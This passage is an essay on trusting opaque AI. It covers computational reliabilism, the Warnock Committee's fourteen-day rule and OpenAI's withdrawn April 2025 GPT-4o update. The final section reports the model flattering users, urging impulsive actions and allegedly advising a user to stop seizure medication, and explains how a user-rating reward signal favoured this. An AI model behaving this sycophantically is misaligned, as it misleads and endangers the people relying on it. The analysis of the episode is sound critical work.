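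In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) describe two ways a process can be opaque. People may have no access to its steps, or they may have access but not enough time to check them all. By that standard, most scientific computing is essentially opaque, and scientists use it anyway. Crooked Timber (2026) suggests weighing the benefit of the output against the effort of checking the process, and points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way.

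Checking every step might not be enough, however. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that someone could trace a neural network's calculations from start to finish and still not see why it classified an image correctly. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing the general rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs.
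- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the program's code carries out those rules.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

People can have any one of these without the others. Astronomers who send telescopes up on balloons may understand their software perfectly and still get false readings, because cosmic rays can change the data stored in the hardware. They would need run transparency to detect that. In another of Creel's examples, scientists working on a survey of the universe ran the same model in two software packages and found coding errors when the results differed. Comparing outputs gave them structural transparency, so testing can sometimes show how a program works.

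In the pneumonia case, the researchers had functional transparency because they could read the rule and see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. To see why this was dangerous, they also needed to know where the data came from, which is part of what Creel calls run transparency. A doctor who knew how hospitals treated asthma might have predicted the error before anyone trained a model. An engineer who could explain every connection in the network but knew nothing about intensive care might have found the rule and left it in.

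### Trusting a reliable process

If nobody can check all the steps, people may still have good reason to believe the result. Durán and Formanek call their version of this idea computational reliabilism. It says that people are entitled to believe the results of a computer simulation if the process that produces them is reliable, and it names four sources of evidence for reliability:

- checks that the program does what its designers meant and fits the world
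- checks that its results hold up when conditions vary
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is only evidence of reliability. Durán compares algorithms to microscopes. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics and because trained scientists can judge what it shows. Most users do not know those laws, but somebody does, so the comparison fits the collective reading better than the idea that only results matter.

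Durán's main example shows why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its accuracy was about 95%, but fell to 48% when they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, so the network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán says this still gives nobody a reason to judge from someone's face that they are a criminal. A computational reliabilist would reject the system because no sound science supports it.

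The same reasoning would have counted against the pneumonia network, since it contradicted what doctors knew about asthma. But someone first had to discover the contradiction. Durán thinks looking inside the face classifier would not have helped, because the features it used could show only how it reached its answer. In a note, Durán grants that a defender of transparency could reply that an explanation might show the network was ignoring everything scientifically relevant. The asthma rule supports that reply.

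Knowing that a system is reliable also doesn't settle what a doctor should do when its prediction conflicts with their own. One option is to go with whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that computational reliabilism does not yet resolve such disagreements. The pneumonia case suggests one reason, since the network could have been better than doctors on average but much worse with asthmatic patients. A doctor who always deferred to it would then have made the worst mistakes with those patients.

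Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose judging the doctor and the system as a team. If the team makes fewer errors than either does alone, that is some evidence that it is reliable. The researchers caution that people can measure this only once they know the right answers, and that a poor doctor and a poor system can pass by making slightly fewer errors together. They also warn that a good overall result can hide failures in a subgroup and may not last after the software changes. Addressing these problems mostly requires more detailed knowledge of behavior.

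Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system. Instead, people need to be able to run the system whenever they like on inputs they choose. With that access, they could have found the asthma error by changing one entry at a time. But Shen grants that interpretability can require less data and can help when people have not fully specified what they want from a system. This was true of the pneumonia models, because nobody had thought to require that asthma not lower a patient's predicted risk.

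*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a systematic review of the arguments, takes a position between the two sides. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues report that approvals of medical AI have accelerated rapidly over the past five to ten years, and that its clinical use has grown exponentially since 2018 from a low level. Regulators have therefore not treated the dispute over opacity as a reason to stop approving medical AI, but this does not show that their tests would catch an error like the one about asthma.

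### A worked example

Some invented numbers show when ignorance makes it wise to hold back, and how far testing can help. Suppose a triage system brings a hospital a benefit of 5 if it works, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case using it does harm of 100. The hospital can choose among four policies. The figures ignore the cost of an inspection or a trial.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
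| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy without checking | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 | −5.5 |
| Do not deploy | | 0 |
| Deploy only if a perfect inspection finds no flaw | 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |
| Deploy only if a trial finds no flaw | 0.9 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 | 2.5 |

The trial catches 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms, so the chance that the hospital deploys a flawed system falls from 10% to 2%.

If the director can neither inspect the system nor run a trial, the best choice is not to deploy it, even though it probably works. The deployment reading is right about that situation, but a missing explanation is not decisive when a trial is available, because the trial makes deployment worthwhile without one. A perfect inspection would be worth 2 more than the trial, so the hospital should choose the trial if the inspection would cost over 2 more.

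The answer depends on how likely a flaw is and how often a trial would catch it. With the same benefit and loss, deploying without any check is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is below about 4.8%. If the chance is 10%, a trial has to catch more than 55% of flaws to beat not deploying. A test on old records would not have caught the asthma error, so a hospital that deployed the system because it passed such a test would have an expected value of −5.5, the same as with no check.

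The director may not know how many flaws a trial would catch. Engineers could plant known flaws in copies of the system and count how many the trial catches, but they can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

A perfect inspection isn't available for a large language model either. An inspection that caught half of all flaws would give an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.5, so it would not justify deployment on its own. But if it were used after the trial and caught half of the flaws the trial missed, it would raise the expected value from 2.5 to 3.5.

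The hospital can also reduce the harm a flaw would do. Suppose nurses keep control of the order of patients and the system only flags some patients for an extra check, so the harm from a flaw falls from 100 to 20. Even if this cuts the benefit from 5 to 3, deploying without an inspection or a trial is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, which is slightly better than not using the system.

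## The Warnock Committee and governing on expert advice

The director in that example would have to get most of the figures from engineers and doctors, as the collective reading permits. Plato and Aristotle asked whether people can govern well when they have to rely on other people's knowledge.

### Makers and users

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the person who uses a thing knows best whether it is good. A flute-player learns from experience which flutes respond well and tells the flute-maker what to make. The maker gets a correct belief about good flutes only by listening to the player, who has the knowledge. Similarly, the rider knows what reins and a bit should be like, but the smith and the leather-worker who make them do not.

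Socrates takes the idea further in Plato's *Euthydemus* (translated in 1924). He says that knowing how to turn rocks into gold would be worthless to someone who did not know how to use gold, and that even knowing how to make people immortal would do no good without knowing how to use immortality. He looks for knowledge that covers both making a thing and using it, and considers the art of the statesman, to whom generals and other specialists hand over what they produce. But he cannot work out what a statesman knows. He rules out crafts such as shoemaking and carpentry, and suggests that it may be how to make other people good, but then admits that he cannot say what they would be good at, except making still more people good. The argument shows that whoever decides how to use a thing needs more than a maker's skill, but it does not establish what else they need.

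In *Politics*, Aristotle applies the point to government. He considers whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account, starting with the objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient well, and that people who know geometry should be the ones to choose a geometer. He replies that a crowd can judge better than a few experts because each person notices something different, although he doubts that this is true of every crowd. He adds that the head of a household judges a house better than its builder, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. He also says that we trust the judgment of educated people who have studied medicine without practicing it as much as a doctor's.

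The guest finds out the same evening whether the food was good, but many users of AI can't judge its results that soon. If a triage system ranks a patient too low, the patient may never learn that the hospital used one. Users are good judges when they feel the effects quickly and can tell what caused them.

The American philosopher John Dewey made a similar argument for democracy in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He was answering skeptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*. Dewey wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. He thought experts who ruled alone would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve. His view is close to the collective reading, since he held that the public does not need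 the experts' skills but does need to be able to judge what their findings mean for common concerns.

Plato drew a much less democratic conclusion. Earlier in the *Republic*, he compares a city to a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They call the true navigator, who studies the seasons, stars and winds, a useless stargazer.

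A pinching shoe hurts at once, but passengers can't feel that a ship is off course and may not find out until it hits a rock. The owner also can't easily tell a navigator from a sailor who merely wants the job. Still, a navigator who knows the stars doesn't therefore know which port the owner ought to visit. The image supports relying on experts about the route, which the owner could do while still choosing the destination.

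### What the committee had to learn

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing a human egg outside the body. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. The press was delighted at first, but people soon worried about what scientists might do with human embryos in laboratories. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee to recommend rules and gave it two years.

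The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee. Six of the sixteen members were doctors, and the others included a judge, a solicitor, social workers and a theologian. Only Anne McLaren, who directed a Medical Research Council unit on the development of mammals, studied embryos for a living.

In *Anne McLaren as Teacher*, Warnock (2001) admits to "a virtually science-free education". She had insisted that the committee include a research scientist who could explain things to the rest. She recalls that most people without scientific training then imagined a fertilized egg looked like the curled-up fetus in one campaign group's logo. McLaren corrected this with diagrams and great patience, and she drafted the account of embryology in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

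A fertilized egg is a single cell that can develop into every tissue of the body and the placenta. It divides into two cells, then four, eight and sixteen, and becomes a hollow ball. A small group of cells inside the ball will form the fetus, while the outer cells help to form the placenta and membranes. A flat plate appears within the small group, and on the fourteenth or fifteenth day some of its cells heap up at one end to form the "primitive streak". Occasionally two streaks form, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise.

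Members had to know this timetable because the organizations that gave evidence wanted research to stop at different points in it.

| Days after fertilization | What happens | Who wanted the limit there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | The embryo starts to attach to the uterus | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| 11–13 | It finishes attaching | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
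| 14 | The primitive streak is about to form or has just begun to | British Medical Association |
| 17 | The nervous system begins to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22–23 | The tube that becomes the spinal cord begins to close | Some of those who thought that only pain mattered, less a few days for safety |

Another proposal was to allow research until the nervous system began to work. The committee could not use that limit because not even the experts knew when that was, but it could still choose among the other options.

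### Why fourteen days

Embryology did not determine where the committee should set the limit on embryo research. Members accepted that no stage of development matters more than the others, since each depends on the one before. They decided to ask how it is right to treat an embryo rather than when life begins, because they thought any answer to the second question would mix facts with moral judgments.

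Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructs the decision from the committee's archives. On 9 November 1983 the members spent a whole day on embryo research, starting with a count of the letters they had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 opposed experiments on embryos. At the December meeting, some members said that scientists widely considered fourteen days a reasonable limit, and the committee then settled on it. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces that limit to an American government report of 1979.

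Warnock explained in a 2008 interview that the committee desperately needed a limit people could count off on a calendar. A limit based on a stage of development would have been open to dispute, because a scientist might propose a more important stage or claim that a particular embryo was developing late. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, called the justification "a bit tortuous", since there is no point at which an embryo becomes special.

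The committee needed a rule that the public could understand and an inspector could enforce. Critics have called the 14-day limit arbitrary, and nothing in biology makes day 14 acceptable and day 15 wrong. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary in the same way, but drivers are safer with it than with an instruction to drive at whatever speed an engineer would approve.

McLaren's influence went beyond supplying facts. Before the November meeting, members received a diagram of early development in which four of the twelve drawings showed a single stage, the formation of the plate of cells. Franklin thinks McLaren's work was very probably behind the diagram, although the paper McLaren wrote for the committee is missing from the archive. Whoever decides which facts to emphasize can steer people who don't know what has been left out. McLaren also had a stake in the outcome, because the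 rules would govern her own field. Warnock was hardly neutral either, having privately told the secretariat that she saw no objection to experiments at any stage.

The other members gave some protection against this. The committee dropped the term "pre-embryo". Warnock later recalled in the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* that the term could imply that the embryo was insignificant before a certain point. John Marshall, a professor of neurology and a Roman Catholic, heard the same explanations as everyone else and joined two social workers in opposing all experiments. They argued that it is wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it, and they predicted that any limit would erode. Four more members accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee approved creating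 them by only nine to seven.

In their written statements, none of the seven dissenters disputed McLaren's account of what happens on each day of an embryo's development. They disagreed with the majority about what research on embryos should be allowed. So the committee relied on McLaren for its facts but did not defer to her on the moral question.

### How the limit has lasted

The committee recommended a licensing authority with inspectors. Its members would include doctors and scientists, but its chair had to be a layperson. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, after six years of argument. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the Act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days at the latest. The limit therefore has a biological basis, but inspectors can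 enforce it just by counting days.

The limit still applied more than thirty years later, and many other countries adopted a version of it. Franklin credits it with making Britain a stable place for controversial research. But for most of that time it restricted scientists very little. The Progress Educational Trust points out in a commentary that until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days. That year researchers destroyed one at thirteen days to comply with the law.

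Once scientists could reach the limit, pressure to change it grew. The British regulator has since recommended extending it to 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The committee's secretariat had warned in 1983 that a technical breakthrough could undermine any cut-off, and the dissenters could say that their prediction is coming true. A supporter could answer that a sensible country should review a rule in public after three decades. The limit's long life is weaker evidence of the committee's wisdom than it seems, because for about 25 years nobody was able to break it.

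### A Warnock committee for AI

Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University, sees the committee as a model for governing AI. According to Princeton University Press, she draws lessons from IVF, the space race and the internet in her book *AI Needs You*, and rejects the usual comparison of AI with the atomic bomb. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone", and argued in an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute that describing AI as too complex for nonexperts is harmful. She also thinks the committee's clear rules encouraged companies to invest.

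Baroness Harding of Winscombe (2026), a different Harding, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords. In *AI Systems*, she asked the government to consider an inquiry like Warnock's. She said that Britain's AI Security Institute studies what models do, but that philosophers, ethicists and social scientists should help decide what models ought to do.

*Ministers don't understand artificial intelligence, so how can they regulate it?*, an opinion piece in City AM, argues that policymakers cannot devise the best rules until they understand the technology, and that the people affected by AI should understand its processes too. The Warnock case partly supports this. Members who pictured a curled-up fetus would have argued about the wrong thing, so they had to learn some embryology. But they learned enough from a few papers and a good teacher, and none of them had to become an embryologist.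 They were like Aristotle's educated person, who has studied medicine but does not practice it.

One reason to doubt that the same approach would work as well for AI is that a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent to the fourteen-day limit, which is easy to measure. A hospital could set a measurable limit for one use, for instance that no patient waits more than twenty minutes without a nurse looking at them, whatever the triage system recommends. Anyone with a clock could check that. But such a rule would be much harder to write for a model that millions of people use for different purposes.

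AI also develops too fast for a process that took the committee two years and Parliament another six. And a limit on AI might restrict what developers already want to do, so they would have more reason to fight it than embryologists had in 1990.

Borders are another difficulty. The committee deliberately made rules for the United Kingdom alone, because countries differed in their moral and legal traditions. That was practical when British inspectors could visit the laboratories doing the work, but people can download an AI model from abroad. Harding looks to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as an example of international cooperation, but the Morning Star's review of her book points out that only two relatively stable powers could reach space at that time.

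### Choosing whom to believe

Aristotle's objection about the geometer applies to any layperson who needs expert advice, because if only an expert can recognize an expert, the layperson has no way to choose one. Warnock asked people who were better placed to judge. Civil servants assured her that McLaren was the person she needed, and they were right. She also relied on personal impressions, telling the minister "He gives me the creeps" when she vetoed one proposed member of the committee.

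Taking someone's word about an expert is reasonable if that person can judge the expert's work and has nothing to gain. The company selling a triage system has a sale to gain, so the director would do better to ask a hospital that has used the system and stopped.

The Warnock Committee had an easier task than the director in one important respect. The medical bodies recommended different limits, but they did not disagree about what happens in an embryo on a given day. Opponents of research would have benefited from exposing a mistake in McLaren's timetable, so the fact that the committee's dissenters did not challenge it is some evidence that it was correct. When experts with opposing aims agree on a fact, a layperson can usually rely on it.

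Researchers often disagree about the facts of AI, including how far people will ever be able to explain what happens inside a large model. And many of the people who know most about a commercial system work for the company that makes it, whereas McLaren worked for a public research council. The director could still test rival experts by asking each to predict in writing how the system will rank fifty invented patients. Comparing the predictions with the results takes no technical skill. The method is much less useful for rare disasters, because one may not occur in fifty cases, or even in five thousand.

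It also helps to notice when experts speak against their own interests. McLaren opposed making genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. She argued that scientists would always be ignorant of the long-term effects, and that this ignorance was itself a moral argument against it. Warnock says that such caution gave McLaren much of her credibility, since nobody could accuse her of being a mad scientist. Likewise, an engineer who volunteers that the system does badly with very short notes gives the director some reason to believe the rest of what they say. That reason is not conclusive, because a salesperson can admit a small fault to hide a large one.

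### What listening to experts can teach

Plato's flute-maker has only a correct belief about flutes, because he got it by listening to the player. If testimony can provide only correct belief, a director who accepts the engineers' word does not know how the system works. The director then fails the requirement on the personal reading, however good the engineers are, but this does not matter on the collective reading, because the engineers know how it works.

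A flute maker needs only correct belief to make good flutes, as long as the player is nearby. When musicians want a new kind of flute, the maker has to ask the player again. Similarly, the director needs new advice each time the company updates its model, so one briefing before the purchase is not enough. The Warnock Committee addressed this problem by recommending a permanent authority that had access to scientific advice and could review new techniques as they appeared.

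McLaren taught the committee the sequence of embryonic development, so members could work out for themselves that a limit of eighteen days would allow research on embryos that had begun to form a nervous system. Being able to say what would follow from such a change is a mark of understanding. If she had only announced that fourteen days was a sensible limit, members could have repeated it but not defended it. People can gain understanding from an expert, but they have to follow the explanation and see how its parts fit together, which takes more time than accepting a conclusion.

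Explanations also get distorted as people pass them on. In an interview for Web of Stories, a scientist who took part in the Royal Society's debates remembered McLaren recommending fourteen days because the primitive streak is the beginning of the nervous system. The Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* describes this as a common mistake, and McLaren's own account puts the first sign of the nervous system at day 17. The mistake did not harm enforcement, since inspectors count days. But anyone who defends the limit on this ground has no reason to object to a limit of sixteen days.

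Wisdom is harder to pass on than understanding. Warnock and Marshall had the same teacher and came to opposite conclusions, so at least one of them didn't learn from her what ought to be done, if she could have taught it. The committee's members reported that their feelings changed as they examined the evidence and argued with one another. This suggests people can help each other judge better, though not just by giving each other the answer.

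### When the experts cannot explain it either

Governing on expert advice assumes that some expert knows how the system works. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that AI now produces important public decisions by processes that nobody, including the engineers who built the systems, can fully explain. Even a committee of engineers could not explain to the director how such a system works.

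But McLaren had little mechanism knowledge either. She could say what an embryo looks like on each day, though biologists in 1984 knew little about the molecular signals that make the primitive streak form. She taught the committee mostly behavior knowledge, which was enough for setting a limit.

The committee took the same approach to freezing. Doctors had used frozen semen for years with reassuring results, so the committee recommended that they continue. Frozen embryos had led to only a few pregnancies, but animal studies suggested that freezing was more likely to kill an embryo than to damage it, and the committee allowed their use to develop under review. There was too little evidence on frozen eggs, so it recommended that doctors not use them in treatment until research had shown that the risk was acceptable. The committee held back where it lacked evidence, as the deployment reading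 would advise, but it looked for evidence of safety in the results of freezing and did not ask for a full explanation of what freezing does to a cell.

Embryology and AI differ more in how far experts can trust what they know about behavior. Human embryos develop in the same order and on nearly the same days, so someone who has studied a few hundred can predict how the next one will develop. An expert on last year's AI triage system may not know which findings still hold for this year's.

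Marwala points out that government officials have always made biased or unexplained decisions. But people can question an official and appeal, which is much harder when an AI system makes millions of decisions a day. He recommends audits that regulators are equipped to carry out, meaningful explanations for the people affected, and clear rules about who is responsible when a system makes a mistake. Auditors could recheck a system's behavior after each update without knowing how it works, though today's engineers may not be able to provide meaningful explanations.

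Experts who cannot explain a system can still tell managers what they don't know about it, as McLaren did with inherited genetic changes. An engineer may not know why the triage system ranks one patient above another, but can report that nobody has tested it on newborns. The director can then decide not to use it for them.

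## The withdrawn ChatGPT update and responsible action under ignorance

An expert's warning protects people only if someone acts on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that some of its testers had doubts about, and withdrew it within days. The company then published two accounts of the episode, which describe what its managers knew when they decided to release the update.

### What happened

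The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, explains that the company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, adds that the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

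OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The suspected cause was in post-training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which may reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct or safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

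Adding a new signal can change what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the company's main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins by 8 to 6. If users' ratings make up 40% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although nobody decided to reward flattery. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, similarly combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

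Before the release, OpenAI ran tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The managers sided with the users, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

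It is unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the release. If they are right, the managers overruled a specific complaint, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague feeling.

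### What was missing

OpenAI had no mechanism knowledge that would have let it predict the flattery. Such knowledge might have helped, but the company found the likely cause within days without it, by looking at what its engineers had changed in the training. That is design knowledge, and OpenAI had it before the release too. Someone could have reasoned that people like praise, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to praise them.

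A test for flattery would also have been enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had already described the danger in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models also discouraged sycophancy.

The trial with users could not replace such a test. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and how people used the model, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. Flattering users would therefore improve a model's results in the trial. The hospital records in the pneumonia case had the same weakness, because a model that underestimated the risk to asthmatic patients scored better on those records.

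The testers' doubt was the only sign that the other checks had missed something. OpenAI describes its decision as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it because of subjective impressions, but it could also have delayed the release a few days to investigate. Testers could have given fifty terrible business plans to the old and new versions and compared the replies, without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

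In OpenAI's defense, a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything. It is hard to tell how seriously a reasonable manager would have taken the testers' unease, because the accounts don't include how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and comparing a few dozen answers would have taken little effort. The managers mainly lacked the judgment to treat a doubt as a reason to find out more.

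OpenAI's promises fit this diagnosis, and none of them depends on understanding what happens inside the model. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It would now treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. It would also consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and would announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

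### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. But he tells himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that he should not suspect the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, and he collects the insurance when it sinks.

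Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him because he got his belief by "stifling his doubts" and had no right to it on the evidence he had. Clifford then asks whether the owner would be less guilty if the ship had made this voyage and many more without trouble. He answers "Not one jot" and says the owner would only have escaped being found out.

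The owner needed to have someone competent examine the hull, and then to act on the report, but he did not need to know how to build a ship. This fits the collective reading of the necessity claim, but not the personal one. No surveyor can examine a language model as thoroughly as a carpenter can examine timber. But OpenAI's problem was easier to find in one way, because a model's flattery is visible to anyone who talks to it, whereas rot can be hidden under paint.

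OpenAI behaved better than the shipowner, since it ran many tests and its managers discussed the doubt before overruling it. But it made a similar mistake by answering the doubt with irrelevant evidence. Past voyages cannot show that an aging hull is still sound, because each one wears it further, and users' approval could not show that the model was honest. Both decisions also involved money. The shipowner wanted to avoid paying for repairs, and by April 2025 OpenAI was using the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

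If Clifford is right about luck, we have to judge the managers' decision by what they knew on April 24, not by how the public reacted, so the outcry does not prove that the release was unwise.

Clifford's general principle is much stricter than his example requires. He says it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He imagines a busy man who says he has no time for the study he would need to judge certain questions competently, and replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." The same reply seems to apply to a hospital director who has no time to study neural networks.

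But Clifford also says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when they don't have enough evidence to believe, because they get that evidence by acting and watching the results. So the director can run a trial of the triage system without believing that it is safe. Acting in order to learn is responsible only if people can survive a failure, so the shipowner could not responsibly test his ship by sending families across an ocean in it.

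### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge made this kind of learning central to his theory of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. Both conditions are rarely met at once. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, other things depend on the technology, and control is "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that everyone knows about the pollution, change is difficult.

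Collingridge thought that better prediction would not solve this. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and soon repair the little damage it does. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list some of the practical advice that follows, including keeping several options open, choosing many small installations over a few huge ones, avoiding large fixed costs and continuing to monitor technologies already in use.

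The argument that managing AI wisely requires knowing how it works starts from the need to foresee what a system will do. Managers who can quickly correct a mistake need less foresight. OpenAI did not foresee that the update would flatter users, but it had kept the previous version and could bring it back in a day.

Still, the correction worked as well as it did partly because the fault was so blatant. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI restored to hundreds of millions of people was also too flattering, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said as much when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

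GPT-4o also became harder to remove. OpenAI had reversed the April update in a day, but removing the model took six months. OpenAI first removed it in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but some users had grown attached to it and protested. OpenAI (2026) explains that it restored the model for subscribers who wanted more time and preferred its style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

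Collingridge names competition as another obstacle to correction, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

Croy's deeper objection is that keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and people can't judge how much to spend unless they can predict roughly how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any. Croy argues that if people were completely ignorant, they would have no more reason to choose the correctable option than any other.

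This seems too strong, since some precautions are useful against almost any mistake. OpenAI had reason to keep the old version even without predicting that the update would flatter users. But Croy is right about monitoring, because people have to know what to look for. OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet for users in psychological distress.

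But managers are seldom completely ignorant. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than he suggested, because a new technology often carries familiar risks. For example, a factory using a new process may emit a gas that chemists understand well. Flattery is also a familiar risk, and people knew how it affects judgment long before neural networks existed.

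### Harm that nobody can undo

The law review article adds that controlling a technology after its damage has become visible works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Restoring an old version of ChatGPT changes its future answers, but it can't undo what someone has already done on the withdrawn version's advice.

Several lawsuits allege this kind of harm. In October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication. She died the day before the model left ChatGPT, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), which also mentions suits by eight states. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that by June there were at least 18 related cases in a coordinated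 California proceeding. These are allegations, and they concern GPT-4o in general, not just the few days of the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but this count cannot show how many would have had a crisis anyway.

By Collingridge's definition, a product's release is easy to correct only if the damage done before its withdrawal is small and easy to repair, even if the company can withdraw it overnight. With 500 million users, an update that causes lasting harm to one user in a million would harm about 500 people in a full release and about five in a release to 1% of users.

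A gradual release therefore limits the damage, but it may not reveal the problem. A trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of showing even one case. Trials small enough to be safe are often too small to detect a rare disaster, so when harm is rare and permanent, managers have to know something in advance.

In OpenAI's case, much of that knowledge came from studying people. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and MIT also ran a monthlong study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely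 people may talk to ChatGPT more, but the finding was a reason to be careful about an update that made people come back more often.

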